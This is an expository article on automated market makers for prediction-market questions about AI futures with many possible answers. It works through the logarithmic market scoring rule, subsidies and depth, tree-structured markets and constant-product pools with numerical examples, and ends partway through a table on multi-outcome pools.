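# Automated market makers for many-outcome questions about AI futures

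## Shares, prices and market makers

A prediction market is a market in claims about future events. The usual claim pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. People who disagree about the chance of the event have a reason to trade, and observers read the price as a forecast. *Mechanisms, Efficiency and Probabilistic Accuracy of Scalable Prediction Markets* (Bergring, 2025) dates the idea to 1988, when the Iowa Electronic Markets opened to study market behaviour and forecast events such as American presidential elections. Traders now bet on elections, inflation figures and the future of artificial intelligence (AI) on sites such as Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi.

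Questions about AI often have many possible answers. If a market lists twenty scenarios, most will have a price of a few per cent, and at any given moment there may be nobody who wants to trade a particular one. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell shares in each scenario, at prices set by a formula.

### Shares and complete sets

A YES share of an answer pays one unit if that answer turns out to be right, and a NO share pays one unit if it turns out to be wrong. The unit can be a dollar or a point of play money. Settlement is the decision on which outcome happened. The site then pays the holders of winning shares.

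As a standard example, suppose someone opens the question "Which of these best describes AI at the end of 2036?", lists 20 answers and puts up a subsidy of 1,000 units. One answer might be a long plateau in what AI systems can do, and another an international halt to development. The twentieth is "Other", which wins if none of the named answers does. Exactly one answer can win, and each starts at a price of 0.05 units, or 5%.

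A complete set is one YES share of every answer. Since exactly one of the 20 answers will win, a complete set is worth one unit at settlement, and at the opening prices it costs 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit. Shares are created in complete sets. On a yes/no question, a complete set is one YES share and one NO share, and Polymarket lets a user exchange one dollar's worth of its currency for a pair, or return a pair to get the dollar back. The money behind the shares stays in reserve until settlement, so winners don't depend on losers being willing to pay.

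With 20 answers, a NO share on the plateau pays out in the same cases as a bundle of YES shares on the other 19, so it should cost the same, 0.95. Berg and Proebsting, who ran many such markets inside Microsoft, advised in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (2009) that anyone who wanted to bet against an answer be offered that bundle, because selling shares one doesn't own creates a debt that somebody has to enforce.

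### When a price is a probability

Suppose a trader thinks the plateau has an 8% chance, and its YES shares cost 0.05. She expects a hundred shares, which cost about 5 units, to pay 8 on average, so she buys until the price reaches 0.08. A trader who thinks the chance is 3% sells, because she expects the shares to pay less than their price. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give this as the basic reason for reading the price as an approximate consensus forecast.

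The argument holds only if the trader cares solely about expected money, so that a 92% chance of losing her stake does not put her off. She must also lose no money by waiting. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a payout worth 8 units on average in ten years' time would be worth only about 5.4 today, and most of her reason to buy would be gone. Finally, she must be certain that the question will be settled according to its wording.

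Even then, it is not obvious whose probability the price represents. A lone trader with enough money will push it to her own belief, but traders in a crowd disagree and have limited budgets. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) showed that when traders care only about expected money and hold different beliefs, the price only narrows their average belief to a range. Suppose every trader has the same budget and bets all of it. At a price of 0.05, one unit of money buys 20 YES shares, and the 20 matching NO shares cost 19 units. The market therefore balances when 5% of traders think the chance is above 5% and the other 95% think it is below. The average belief in that crowd could be anywhere between 0.25% and 9.75%.

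Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders seldom stake everything they have. They modelled traders who grow more cautious as they put more of their wealth at risk. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard form of this caution, the price exactly equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. For other forms, and with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at 55 cents, while about 62% of people in polls thought he was the likelier winner. Under every set of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the average belief that fitted both figures was close to 55%.

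That is reassuring for prices near the middle, but the gaps in the model were largest for prices close to 0 and 1. An error of one percentage point is trivial at 55% but amounts to a fifth of the price at 5%.

### Two ways to trade

An order book is a list of traders' own offers to buy and sell, and a trade needs a matching offer. Gnosis' *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets*, a software developer's guide, gives an example. Alice thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is at least 80%, and Bob thinks it is at most 70%. Alice puts in $7.50 and Bob $2.50, which together back ten complete sets. Alice takes the ten YES shares and Bob the ten NO shares. She has paid 75 cents for each share, which she values at 80 cents or more, and he has paid 25 cents for each share, which he values at 30 cents or more. From these prices, an onlooker can put the chance of rain at about 75%.

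If Bob is asleep, Alice's offer waits. A program can trade with her instead. Suppose it starts with $10, which it converts into ten YES and ten NO shares, and prices YES at 50 cents. Alice pays the program $10. It turns her money into ten more complete sets, keeps all the NO shares and gives her 15.85 YES shares, a number set by its pricing formula (here the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR). She has paid an average of 63 cents a share, and the next share costs 75 cents. No other trader had to be awake or agree with the program's price. If it rains, Alice gains $5.85 and the program is left with $4.15 of its original $10. If it stays dry, the program ends up with $20.

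So the sponsor of the program may lose money, and that possible loss is much of the reason to use a market maker for a question with few traders. An order book only moves money from one trader to another. A trader with no risk of her own to insure should ask what the person on the other side knows, and if all traders reasoned this way, none of them would trade. The sponsor's expected loss changes this, as Chen and Pennock explain, because informed traders can now profit as a group.

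The economist Robin Hanson designed the LMSR with thin markets in mind. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), he points out that traders on an order book must coordinate on what to trade and when, and that an offer left open for a long time is likely to be accepted by someone with newer information. He also describes a case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. An ordinary market cannot reveal what that person knows, because nobody will trade with them. This situation is common when a question has many possible answers, because the same few traders are spread over more things to trade.

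*The Gates Hillman prediction market* (Othman and Sandholm, 2013) describes a market on when Carnegie Mellon University's new computer science buildings would open. Othman and Sandholm ran it with an automated market maker instead of an order book. The market had 365 possible days but only 169 active traders. They still placed almost 40,000 bets, according to *Automated market-making in the large* (2010). A separate order book for each day probably would not have supported that much trading.

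### Cost function, subsidy and depth

A cost function is a formula for the total that traders have paid for the shares sold so far. A trader pays the amount by which a trade raises that total. In the standard example, which uses the LMSR, this is 5.78 units for 100 YES shares of the plateau. The purchase moves the plateau to 6.6% and each of the other 19 answers to 4.9%.

The subsidy is money that a sponsor puts into a market maker to make trading possible, and that the market maker may lose to traders. The 1,000 units in the example are the most the LMSR can lose, however many people trade. It loses nearly all of that if traders push the winning answer close to 100% before settlement, so the sponsor pays the most when traders have given her the most information. She loses nothing if the final prices are still 5% each, but in that case she has also learned nothing from the traders.

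Depth is the amount of money needed to move a price by a given amount. Doubling the plateau's price from 5% to 10% costs about 18 units, for which the buyer gets about 249 shares. With a subsidy of 100 units instead of 1,000, the same move would cost 1.8 units. A surprising small price on a long list of answers may therefore reflect very little money.

An automated market maker always has a price, but it may not be a good one. Buying 10,000 plateau shares in the standard example would cost 9,000 units, 18 times what they would cost at the opening price. Order books can also be shallow for low-priced shares. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) counted 673 active Polymarket markets on 24 September 2026 in which the less likely side traded between 0.5 and 5 cents with at least two weeks to go. In 514 of them, 10,000 shares cost a median of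 6.6 times what they would cost at the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell.

### What the sites run

As of late 2026, Manifold is the only one of the three sites that relies on an automated market maker. It uses play money called mana, which users cannot convert to cash, and everyone starts with 1,000 mana. A new trade fills first against other users' standing offers and then against the market maker, according to Manifold's user guide. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes this market maker as a variant of the constant-product pool, which keeps the product of its share balances fixed. The fee for creating a question becomes the question's first subsidy, and anyone can add more. The creator also settles the question, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases, so the certainty of settlement depends a good deal on the creator.

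Polymarket and Kalshi use real money and order books. Polymarket's traders hold a dollar-denominated token, and their trades settle on a blockchain. Kalshi is an American exchange that the federal derivatives regulator approved in 2020. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) recounts that Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later replaced it with an order book, citing tighter spreads, support for traders' own offers, and growth without a subsidy for each market. An order book still needs someone to post offers. The trading firm Susquehanna has done this on Kalshi as a dedicated market maker since 2024, Bergring reports, but such firms favor markets with high trading volume. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) treats continuous quoting by these firms as impractical for obscure or short-lived questions.

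In a 2024 comparison that Bergring summarises, Karimi and Dimitrov found that subsidised market makers took in new information better than order books when a market had few trades, while order books did better above roughly 980 trades. This is one study, and the exact figure probably won't carry over to other sites, but many answers on a list of AI scenarios will never get that many trades.

The mechanism affects what a displayed price means. On Manifold, a program sets the price and will trade at it, at least for a small amount. On Polymarket, the displayed price is the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If these are more than ten cents apart, the site shows the price of the last trade instead. An answer with a buyer at 1 cent and a seller at 9 cents therefore appears as 5%, though nobody has offered to trade at 5 cents.

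### Three kinds of question

In the standard example, exactly one answer wins and shares in all the others pay nothing. The prices should total 100%, because a complete set of shares pays exactly one unit. Manifold offers this as a setting for multiple-choice questions, and Polymarket calls its version a negative-risk market.

In other questions, several answers can win. "Which of these will happen by 2030?" might list a treaty on AI, a year of falling investment and a proof of a famous conjecture, and all three could come true, or none. Each answer is then a separate yes/no question, so the prices can validly total 240% and are not shares of a whole.

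Questions about a date or a number usually divide it into ranges, only one of which wins. Berg and Proebsting describe a market on a product's annual sales with four ranges, where a share in each starts at $25 and pays $100 if that range wins. A trader spends $5,000 on the range from 1 to 1.5 million units and gets 174 shares. The price of that range rises to $32.67, and the prices of the other three fall to $22.44 each. The formula ignores how close the ranges are to each other, so an adjacent range falls as much as the most distant one, although someone who learns that sales will be near 1.4 million should also consider 1.6 million more likely.

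Some questions about AI dates use deadlines as answers, and these are easy to misread. If the answers are "before 2028", "before 2029" and "before 2030", an event in 2027 makes all of them win, whereas only one answer can win if they are "in 2027", "in 2028" and so on. With deadlines, the chance that the event happens in 2028 is the "before 2029" price minus the "before 2028" price.

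## The logarithmic market scoring rule with many outcomes

The LMSR grew out of scoring rules, which are formulas for paying a single forecaster based on the probabilities she reported and the outcome that happened. The logarithmic scoring rule, which I. J. Good published in 1952, pays her b ln r plus a constant. Here r is the probability she gave to the outcome that happened, ln is the natural logarithm, and b sets the size of the stakes.

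Under this rule, a forecaster who cares only about expected money can do no better than to report her true beliefs. Suppose she believes the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, but reports r₁, r₂ and so on. Compared with an honest report, her expected payment changes by b times the sum of pᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ). Since ln x is never more than x − 1, that sum is at most the sum of (rᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

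When a sponsor wants one forecast from ten people, the method requires her to pay all ten and still leaves her with ten different answers to combine. Hanson points out that a good formula for combining them is hard to find. For instance, the formula should keep two events independent if every forecaster thinks they are, and it should give the same result whether the forecasters take in new information before or after the pooling. Any formula that meets both conditions just reproduces one forecaster's answer.

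His solution was to let people share one scoring rule in sequence. There is one current forecast, and anyone may replace it. Whoever does so receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the old one. Her report doesn't affect the old forecast's score, so her best report is still her honest belief. The difference can be negative, so she has to deposit the most she could lose.

In the standard example, b is about 334 and all 20 answers start at 5%. The first trader raises the plateau to 8% and shrinks the other answers in proportion, to 4.84% each. If the plateau wins, she gains 334 × ln(0.08/0.05), or about 157 units. If any other answer wins, she loses about 10.7. A second trader then lowers the plateau from 8% to 3%, and stands to lose 327 units if it wins and gain 17.7 if it doesn't. The 8% cancels out when the sponsor settles with both traders. If the plateau wins, the sponsor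 collects about 170 units, as if one person had moved the forecast from 5% to 3%. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that the sponsor's net payment always depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people reported in between.

### From scores to shares

The first trader's bet has the same payoffs as buying 168 YES shares for 10.7 units. Any change of forecast can be expressed as a purchase of shares in this way, and the cost function follows from this equivalence.

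Let qᵢ be the number of YES shares of answer i that traders hold, and let C be all the money in the till, from the sponsor and the traders together. If answer i wins, the traders collect qᵢ, so their gain as a group is qᵢ − C plus a constant. Under the shared scoring rule, their gain is b ln pᵢ plus a constant, where pᵢ is the current forecast. The two descriptions match for every answer if qᵢ − C = b ln pᵢ, which means that

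pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C)/b).

The forecasts have to add up to 1, and only one value of C makes them do so:

C = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)).

This is the LMSR's cost function. Putting it back into the line before gives the price formula:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)).

The same number is the slope of the cost function, so it is what a trader pays per share for a very small purchase. The prices always sum to 1 because the numerators for all the answers add up to the denominator. A complete set, meaning one share of every answer, also always costs 1. If someone buys ten shares of every answer, each exponential grows by the same factor, so no price changes and C rises by exactly ten.

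A program that runs the formula needs to handle small numbers carefully. Berg and Proebsting list rounding, and errors that let traders cheat the market, among the practical problems they dealt with at Microsoft. A share of an answer at 0.1% costs a tenth of a cent, so a program that rounded to the nearest cent would give it away for free.

### How much the sponsor can lose

Before anyone trades, every q is zero, so the cost function C equals b ln n, where n is the number of answers. The sponsor puts this amount in the till at the start. If answer i wins, the payout from the till is qᵢ. The sum inside the logarithm contains exp(qᵢ/b) plus other positive terms, so C is always larger than qᵢ. Since the till holds C after every trade, it always covers the payout, and the sponsor never loses more than b ln n.

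A sponsor with 1,000 units can turn this round and set b to 1,000 / ln n. A longer list then leaves her with a thinner market:

| Answers | b | Cost of moving one answer from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,443 | 14.6 units |
| 20 | 334 | 3.4 units |
| 365 | 169 | 1.7 units |

The logarithm grows slowly, so the step from 20 answers to 365 only halves the depth.

Equal starting prices often make little sense. A sponsor may think one scenario is much likelier than the rest, and open it at 81% and the other 19 at 1% each. If an answer that started at price p wins, she can lose at most b ln(1/p). With b still at 334, that is 1,537 units for an answer that started at 1%, and 2,306 for one that started at 0.1%.

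A lower starting price for an answer raises the sponsor's possible loss because traders can buy more shares while the price is very low. Traders who move the price from 0.1% to 1% pay about 3 units for 772 shares, each of which pays one unit if the answer wins. Each tenfold reduction in the starting price adds b ln 10, here 769 units, to the sponsor's possible loss.

Such a loss is also less likely. Hanson shows that if the sponsor opens the market at her own beliefs, her expected loss is at most b times the entropy of the opening prices. Entropy, the sum of −pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures uncertainty. The bound on her expected loss is 349 units for the lopsided prices and 1,000 for equal prices. Her expected loss can therefore be smaller even though her worst-case loss is larger. If she has only 1,000 units, she must cut b from 334 to 217, which makes every price in the market easier to move.

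### Prices near zero

*Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the cost of s shares at price p as b ln(1 − p + p exp(s/b)). Raising a price from p to p′ therefore costs b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). To lower a price from p to p′, a trader buys NO shares (or the equivalent bundle of all the other answers), which costs b ln(p/p′).

In the standard example, suppose one trader finds an answer priced at 0.1%, believes its probability is 1% and raises the price. Another finds it priced at 1%, believes its probability is 0.1% and lowers the price.

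| | Raise from 0.1% to 1% | Lower from 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | 772 YES | 772 NO |
| Cost, all lost if wrong | 3.0 units | 769 units |
| Profit if right | 769 units | 3.0 units |
| Profit if right, as a share of the cost | 25,400% | 0.39% |
| Expected profit, by the trader's own belief | 4.7 units | 2.2 units |

In the two trades, each trader's possible profit is the other's possible loss. A NO share on an answer at 1% costs 99 cents and can earn at most one cent. To earn 3 units from such shares, a trader has to buy hundreds of them at nearly full price. A bank deposit at 4% a year earns 0.39% in about five weeks, but a question about AI in 2036 ties the money up for ten years.

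The expected profits are of the same order, 4.7 and 2.2 units. The formula therefore gives the sceptic a fair reason to trade, but she needs about 250 times as much money as the enthusiast to do so. Under the scoring rule, moving a forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely improves the score if the answer fails, because the probability assigned to that result rises only from 99% to 99.9%. If the answer wins, the new forecast gave it only a tenth of the earlier probability, and the trader has to deposit enough to cover the resulting loss.

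The sceptic's position improves if she thinks many answers are too high at once. Suppose 19 answers stand at 1% and the twentieth at 81%, and she believes that each of the 19 deserves 0.1%. She can buy YES shares of the twentieth until it reaches 98.1%, which lowers each of the others to 0.1%. The trade costs the same 769 units, because at most one of the 19 can win, and it earns 64 units instead of 3, a return of 8.3%, which is still under 1% a year over ten years. With separate yes/no markets she would have to pay for each correction in full. A single LMSR over the whole list makes it much cheaper to correct many overpriced long shots, provided that the probability removed from them should go to the favourite.

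### What one bet does to the other answers

The ratio of answer j's price to answer k's price is exp((qⱼ − qₖ)/b), which doesn't depend on any other answer. When someone buys shares in the plateau answer, the price ratio between any two other answers therefore doesn't change.

Hanson calls the general property modularity, meaning that people can correct the part of a forecast they know about without disturbing the rest. For example, a trader may have no view on whether AI will stall, but think that if it does, an international halt is three times as likely as a plateau. If both are priced at 5%, she can move the halt to 7.5% and the plateau to 2.5%. She gains 135 units if the halt wins, loses 231 if the plateau wins, and breaks even if any of the other 18 answers wins. The prices of those 18 don't change. Hanson proved that with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property.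 Under any other scoring rule, some bets of this kind would also change the prices of answers on which the trader took no risk.

He proved a second result that matters for questions about several AI developments at once. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. A single LMSR over all the combinations can lose at most b ln 1,024, the same as ten separate yes/no markets with the same b. Traders could then bet on a treaty given a fall in investment, without raising the sponsor's maximum loss. But prices become hard to compute as questions are added. A computer can easily add up 1,024 terms, but fifty yes/no questions have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2011), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, recall that computing exact LMSR prices for bets on pairs of events belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast method.

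The other answers should keep their ratios if the buyer knows only that the plateau is more likely than people thought. But scenarios can be related, just as neighbouring sales ranges are. Suppose she has learned that chip factories can't keep up with demand. That would also make "slow, steady growth" more likely and "an explosion of capabilities by 2030" less likely. If she buys only the plateau and raises its price from 5% to 20%, the LMSR lowers both of the others from 5% to 4.2%, even though the news should have raised the price of slow growth.

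She could buy both answers as a bundle, but she would have to notice that the neighbouring answer matters. Raising each to 20% costs 135 units, compared with 57 for the plateau alone. Someone else might correct the neighbouring answer later, but perhaps nobody will on a list of 20 scenarios with few traders.

The problem is worse when the scenarios overlap. An AI treaty and a fall in investment could both happen, but if a question's creator lists them as mutually exclusive outcomes, every purchase of one lowers the price of the other. The same LMSR formula avoids this error if the outcomes are the four combinations of the two events. Suppose the treaty has a 20% chance, and investment has a 50% chance of falling if there is a treaty and a 25% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of a fall is then 30%. If a trader raises the chance of the treaty to 40%, the two conditional chances don't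 change, as Hanson's theorem requires, and the chance of a fall rises to 35%.

### The Gates Hillman market

The largest early test of the LMSR on a long list of outcomes was a market on which day Carnegie Mellon's new computer science buildings would open. Its designers wanted a probability distribution rather than a single number. Othman and Sandholm give the example of an inflation market in which half the traders expect a very low figure and half a very high one. The consensus would fall in the middle, and it could mislead anyone who based a policy on it even if it were a correct average. The same could happen with an AI milestone that some people expect within three years and others not for decades.

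Nobody wants to trade 365 answers one day at a time, so traders chose a first and a last day, and the market maker sold them shares that paid if the buildings opened on any day in that span. The market ran from September 2008 to August 2009 and converged on the correct date as the opening approached, according to *Research Corner Gates Building Prediction Market*, an article from the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. *Automated Market Making* (2012), a doctoral thesis on the project, also counts the forecast as a success.

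This is encouraging but limited evidence. The university made official announcements about the opening while the market was running, and any forecast of a building's opening should improve as the date gets closer. Othman and Sandholm found that prices both reacted to the official news and anticipated it, which suggests that traders contributed information beyond the announcements. But the buildings opened only once, so the market can't show whether days priced at 0.3% happen 0.3% of the time. For a list of unlikely AI scenarios, a reader would most like to know whether such low prices are accurate.

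The market also exposed two flaws in its pricing, which *Automated market-making in the large* names spikiness and liquidity-insensitivity. Spikiness means that some days are priced far above the days next to them. The LMSR makes such spikes cheap to create. With 365 days and a subsidy of 1,000 units, a trader can raise the price of a single day from 0.27% to 2% for about 3 units. That price is then more than seven times the price of the day before or after, although few people could have a reason to think the day seven times as likely. Anyone who pushes the price back down must tie up 337 units to earn those 3, so spikes can survive even when every other trader thinks they are wrong.

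Liquidity-insensitivity means that the market maker's prices respond to a bet in the same way regardless of how much trading came before. This too follows from the cost formula, which contains only the current price, the number of shares and b. A purchase that moves a day from 1% to 2% costs the same whether it is the tenth trade or the forty-thousandth. The sponsor has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade. If b is too low, each trade moves prices sharply, and if it is too high, a small group of traders can hardly move them. According to the group's project report to the National Science Foundation, reproduced on Grantome, these findings led the group to design a market maker whose liquidity increases as people trade, and the University of Texas used it for a similar market on its own new building.

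These flaws may partly explain why real-money sites prefer order books. Moallemi and Robinson (2024) suggest another reason in *pm-AMM*: existing automated market makers are poorly suited to outcome shares, whose volatility changes with the event's probability and the time left.

### What any cost function must do

To find out whether another formula would do better, Abernethy and colleagues wrote down what a reasonable market maker should do, then worked out which formulas meet those requirements.

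They first required that a trader pay the same whether she buys a bundle of shares all at once or in pieces, which alone implies that a cost function exists. They then required that buying a bundle never make that bundle cheaper, so the cost function must curve upwards. They also required that no trader be able to make a guaranteed profit, and that traders be able to move the prices to any set of beliefs. When exactly one answer can win, these last two requirements mean that the possible prices are exactly the sets of probabilities that add up to 1. If the prices of 20 answers totalled 0.97, a trader could buy one share of each for 0.97 and collect one unit at settlement.

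Many formulas pass these tests, but all of them trade depth against the sponsor's worst loss. Abernethy and colleagues measure depth by how slowly prices change at the point where they change fastest. The sponsor's worst loss is at least proportional to this depth. A formula can shift depth from one range of prices to another, but increasing depth at every price raises the lower bound on the worst loss.

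The quadratic scoring rule gives the market the same depth at every price and caps the sponsor's loss at a fixed limit, however many answers there are. But an answer's price can reach zero and stay there. The other answers then cost one unit together, so a trader who buys all of them can at best get that unit back. Under the LMSR, a price can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so a trader who thinks an unlikely scenario is possible always has some bet to make.

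*Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings* (Othman and Sandholm, 2012) explains another way to build cost functions, one that Chen and Pennock introduced in 2007. The designer gives the market maker a set of beliefs and a utility function, which is a formula that assigns a value to each level of wealth. The market maker then prices every trade so that its expected utility stays constant. If the utility of wealth w is −exp(−w/b), the result is the LMSR. A trader with this utility function takes the same risks whether she is rich or poor, which explains why the LMSR doesn't get deeper as it takes in more money.

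Logarithmic utility gives a different market maker. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a trade that could use up the market maker's starting wealth cannot leave its expected utility unchanged. The market maker can therefore never lose more than it started with, however many answers there are. With two answers that start at 50%, it is the constant-product pool.

### When the outcomes never run out

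Dates and quantities have no natural list of answers. A sponsor who asks when some AI milestone will arrive can divide the next ten years into years, days or minutes. With b at 100, the LMSR's maximum loss is 230 units for 10 years, 820 for 3,652 days, and 1,548 for 5.3 million minutes. This bound, b ln n, grows without limit as the intervals get smaller. If the sponsor keeps to a budget of 1,000 units, b falls from 434 to 122 to 65 across the same three divisions, and approaches zero as the intervals shrink further.

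Gao, Chen and Pennock, in *Betting on the Real Line*, proved that using a continuous range of outcomes does not avoid this. The sponsor then loses b times the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial price density (price per unit of length) at the true value. If traders put nearly all the probability on an interval of width d, the density there approaches 1/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks.

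A minimum width for bets doesn't limit the market maker's loss either. Suppose that nobody may bet on less than a year. One trader buys the 12 months that end on 1 June 2031, and another buys the 12 months that begin on 31 May. The two intervals share only one day. If both traders keep buying, almost all of the probability ends up on that day. Traders can make the overlap as short as they like, so the loss still has no limit.

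The market maker with logarithmic utility can still be used with infinitely many outcomes, because its loss can't exceed its starting wealth. Othman and Sandholm proposed such market makers for bets on earthquakes and hurricanes, where traders could pick any range of places and dates. To set a price, the program has to solve an equation over the whole range of possible outcomes, usually by numerical approximation.

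### Markets built as trees

Dudík and colleagues kept the LMSR but changed how the program stores and divides the outcomes. They arranged the range as a tree, with the whole range at the top and each branch splitting an interval into two smaller ones. Traders can choose any start and end point, and the program adds a branch when somebody bets on a new boundary.

In their first design, every branch stores the number of shares sold on its interval and a partial sum of the exponentials below it. To quote a price, the program walks down the tree and combines a few stored numbers instead of adding up every outcome. With a million intervals, the walk takes about 20 steps. The prices are exactly those of the ordinary LMSR, though, so the possible loss still grows with the precision of the bets.

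Their second design also limits the loss. Each level of the tree is a separate LMSR with its own liquidity parameter. Level 1 splits the range into halves, level 2 into quarters, and level k into 2ᵏ pieces. Level k can lose at most k bₖ ln 2, where bₖ is its liquidity parameter. If bₖ shrinks fast enough from level to level, the total loss stays finite however many levels there are. Suppose b is 361 at level 1 and halves at each level below. The levels can then lose at most 250, 250, 187.5, 125 and 78 units, and so on, for a total of 1,000 over infinitely many levels. The market is deeper on the decade than on the day, which is probably how the sponsor would want to divide her money.

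Prices in separate markets can become inconsistent. The first half of the range might cost 0.50 at level 1 while its two quarters together cost 0.60 at level 2. The program then buys the half and sells the quarters until the two prices agree, and passes the gain to the trader whose purchase caused the mismatch. These automatic trades always cancel out at settlement, so they add nothing to the sponsor's greatest possible loss.

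In simulations by Dudík and colleagues, prices at both coarse and fine resolution settled quickly, almost as well as in a market designed for only one resolution. The traders were programs, and people may spread their attention differently.

The tree doesn't solve the neighbour problem and can make it worse. Suppose a milestone will arrive between 2027 and 2034, with four two-year ranges at 25% each and the same b at both levels. In an ordinary LMSR, a trader who buys enough shares in 2027–28 to raise it to 50% lowers the other three ranges to 16.7% each. Buying the same number of shares in the tree raises 2027–28 to 43.9%, lowers the adjacent range, 2029–30, to 14.6%, and lowers the two later ranges only to 20.7% each. The coarse market shifts only slightly towards the first half of the period, so most of the fall lands on the other range in that half. A trader who means "around 2028" has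 to choose a wider interval or buy several that overlap.

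## Constant-product pools

Blockchain users pay for every step of a calculation, and Gnosis' *On-chain automated market makers for prediction markets* points out that the LMSR's logarithms become expensive when a question has many outcomes. A constant-product pool avoids logarithms. Uniswap, a blockchain exchange, popularized the formula for swapping digital currencies, and prediction markets then adapted it.

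### A pool with two outcomes

Suppose the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, and a trader pays m units for YES shares. The program turns her money into m complete sets and adds them to the pool, which now holds y + m YES shares and n + m NO shares. It then hands her just enough YES shares, s, to bring the product of the two balances back to its old value:

(y + m − s)(n + m) = yn.

The NO shares she didn't want stay in the pool. Solving for s gives

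s = m + ym/(n + m).

The first m shares are the YES halves of the complete sets she paid for. The rest are what the pool gives her in exchange for the NO halves. If the purchase is very small, n + m is almost n, and each unit of money buys 1 + y/n shares. The price of a YES share is therefore

n/(y + n),

which is the NO balance divided by the total. This looks backwards at first, but a pool that has sold many YES shares has few left. The price of a NO share is y/(y + n), so the two prices always add up to 1.

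Gnosis also works through the trade between Alice and the program under this formula. The pool starts with ten YES and ten NO shares, so the product is 100. Alice's $10 raises both balances to 20. The pool gives her 15 YES shares and keeps 5, because 5 × 20 = 100. She pays an average of 67 cents a share, and the price rises to 20/25, or 80%. With the same subsidy and bet, the LMSR price rose to 75%, so the pool is somewhat shallower in the middle of the range.

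Neither balance can reach zero, because the product would then be zero. A sponsor who funds the pool with ten complete sets can therefore lose at most $10, the same limit as under the LMSR.

The pool should hold shares but no cash. In a design proposal for the blockchain prediction market Zeitgeist, Kliemann explains that when Zeitgeist's pools also held its currency, traders could get a share either by swapping currency for it in the pool or by buying a complete set and selling the shares they didn't want. The two methods usually gave different prices, so a trader could profit from the difference without knowing anything about the question.

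### Opening away from 50%

A pool with equal balances has a price of 50%. Kliemann quotes Manifold's example of a sponsor who has $100 and wants to open at 33%. She converts the money into 100 complete sets, each containing one YES share and one NO share. The pool needs 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares, since 50/150 is a third, so she has 50 NO shares left over. If she wanted to open at 1%, the pool would take 100 YES shares and one NO share, and she would keep the other 99 NO shares. Each of these pays her $1 if the answer is NO, but until then they add no liquidity to the pool.

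Manifold solved this by putting weights into the formula. Its pool for a yes/no question keeps

yᵖ × n¹⁻ᵖ = k

fixed, where p is the probability at which the creator opens the question. Working through a very small purchase as before gives a price of

pn/(pn + (1 − p)y).

When the balances are equal, the price is p. The sponsor can therefore put all 100 complete sets into the pool, whatever the opening price. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* dates the change to 15 March 2022. Under the older system, a bettor could not know her payout in advance, but now 100 YES shares always pay 100 if YES wins.

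In the terms of the previous section, the weighted pool is a market maker with logarithmic utility that believes the creator's opening probability.

The weights help only modestly. Kliemann finds that bets move prices by similar amounts in two pools that open at 80% with $100, one with weights and one with leftover shares, and calls the problem mostly cosmetic. For a very small bet, the weighted pool is 1.6 times as deep at 80% and 1.9 times as deep at 5%, and it is never more than twice as deep.

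The same method works when someone adds money later. Suppose a pool with p = 1/2 has reached 50 YES and 200 NO shares, a price of 80%, and a user adds 100 complete sets. The balances become 150 and 300, and the price would fall to 67% if p stayed the same, but resetting p to 2/3 keeps it at 80%. According to a Manifold user's post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), yes/no questions still worked this way in October 2025, but multiple-choice questions did not, and adding money to them wasted some of it.

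### Many outcomes in one pool

*New market types*, an early design note, suggests extending the pool to more answers by keeping the product of all the balances fixed. Let rᵢ be the pool's balance of answer i. A trader pays a small amount m for answer i, every balance grows by m, and the pool hands over s shares of answer i. The product stays the same if the proportional changes cancel:

s/rᵢ = m/r₁ + m/r₂ + … + m/rₙ.

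The price, m/s, is therefore

(1/rᵢ) / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ).

Each answer's price is proportional to one divided by the pool's balance of that answer's shares, and the prices add up to 1. In the standard example, the sponsor deposits 1,000 units, which puts 1,000 shares of each of the 20 answers into the pool, so each answer opens at 5%.

Now suppose traders push one answer down while the other 19 stay equal to each other. Let x be the balance of that answer and z the balance of each of the others. The price formula gives x/z = (1 − p)/(19p), where p is now the price of the answer, and the product xz¹⁹ stays at 1,000²⁰. Solving the two equations gives

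z = 1,000 × (19p/(1 − p))^(1/20),

and x follows from the ratio.

| Price of the answer | Its balance, x | Balance of each other answer, z |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4,798 | 920.8 |
| 0.1% | 43,129 | 820.3 |

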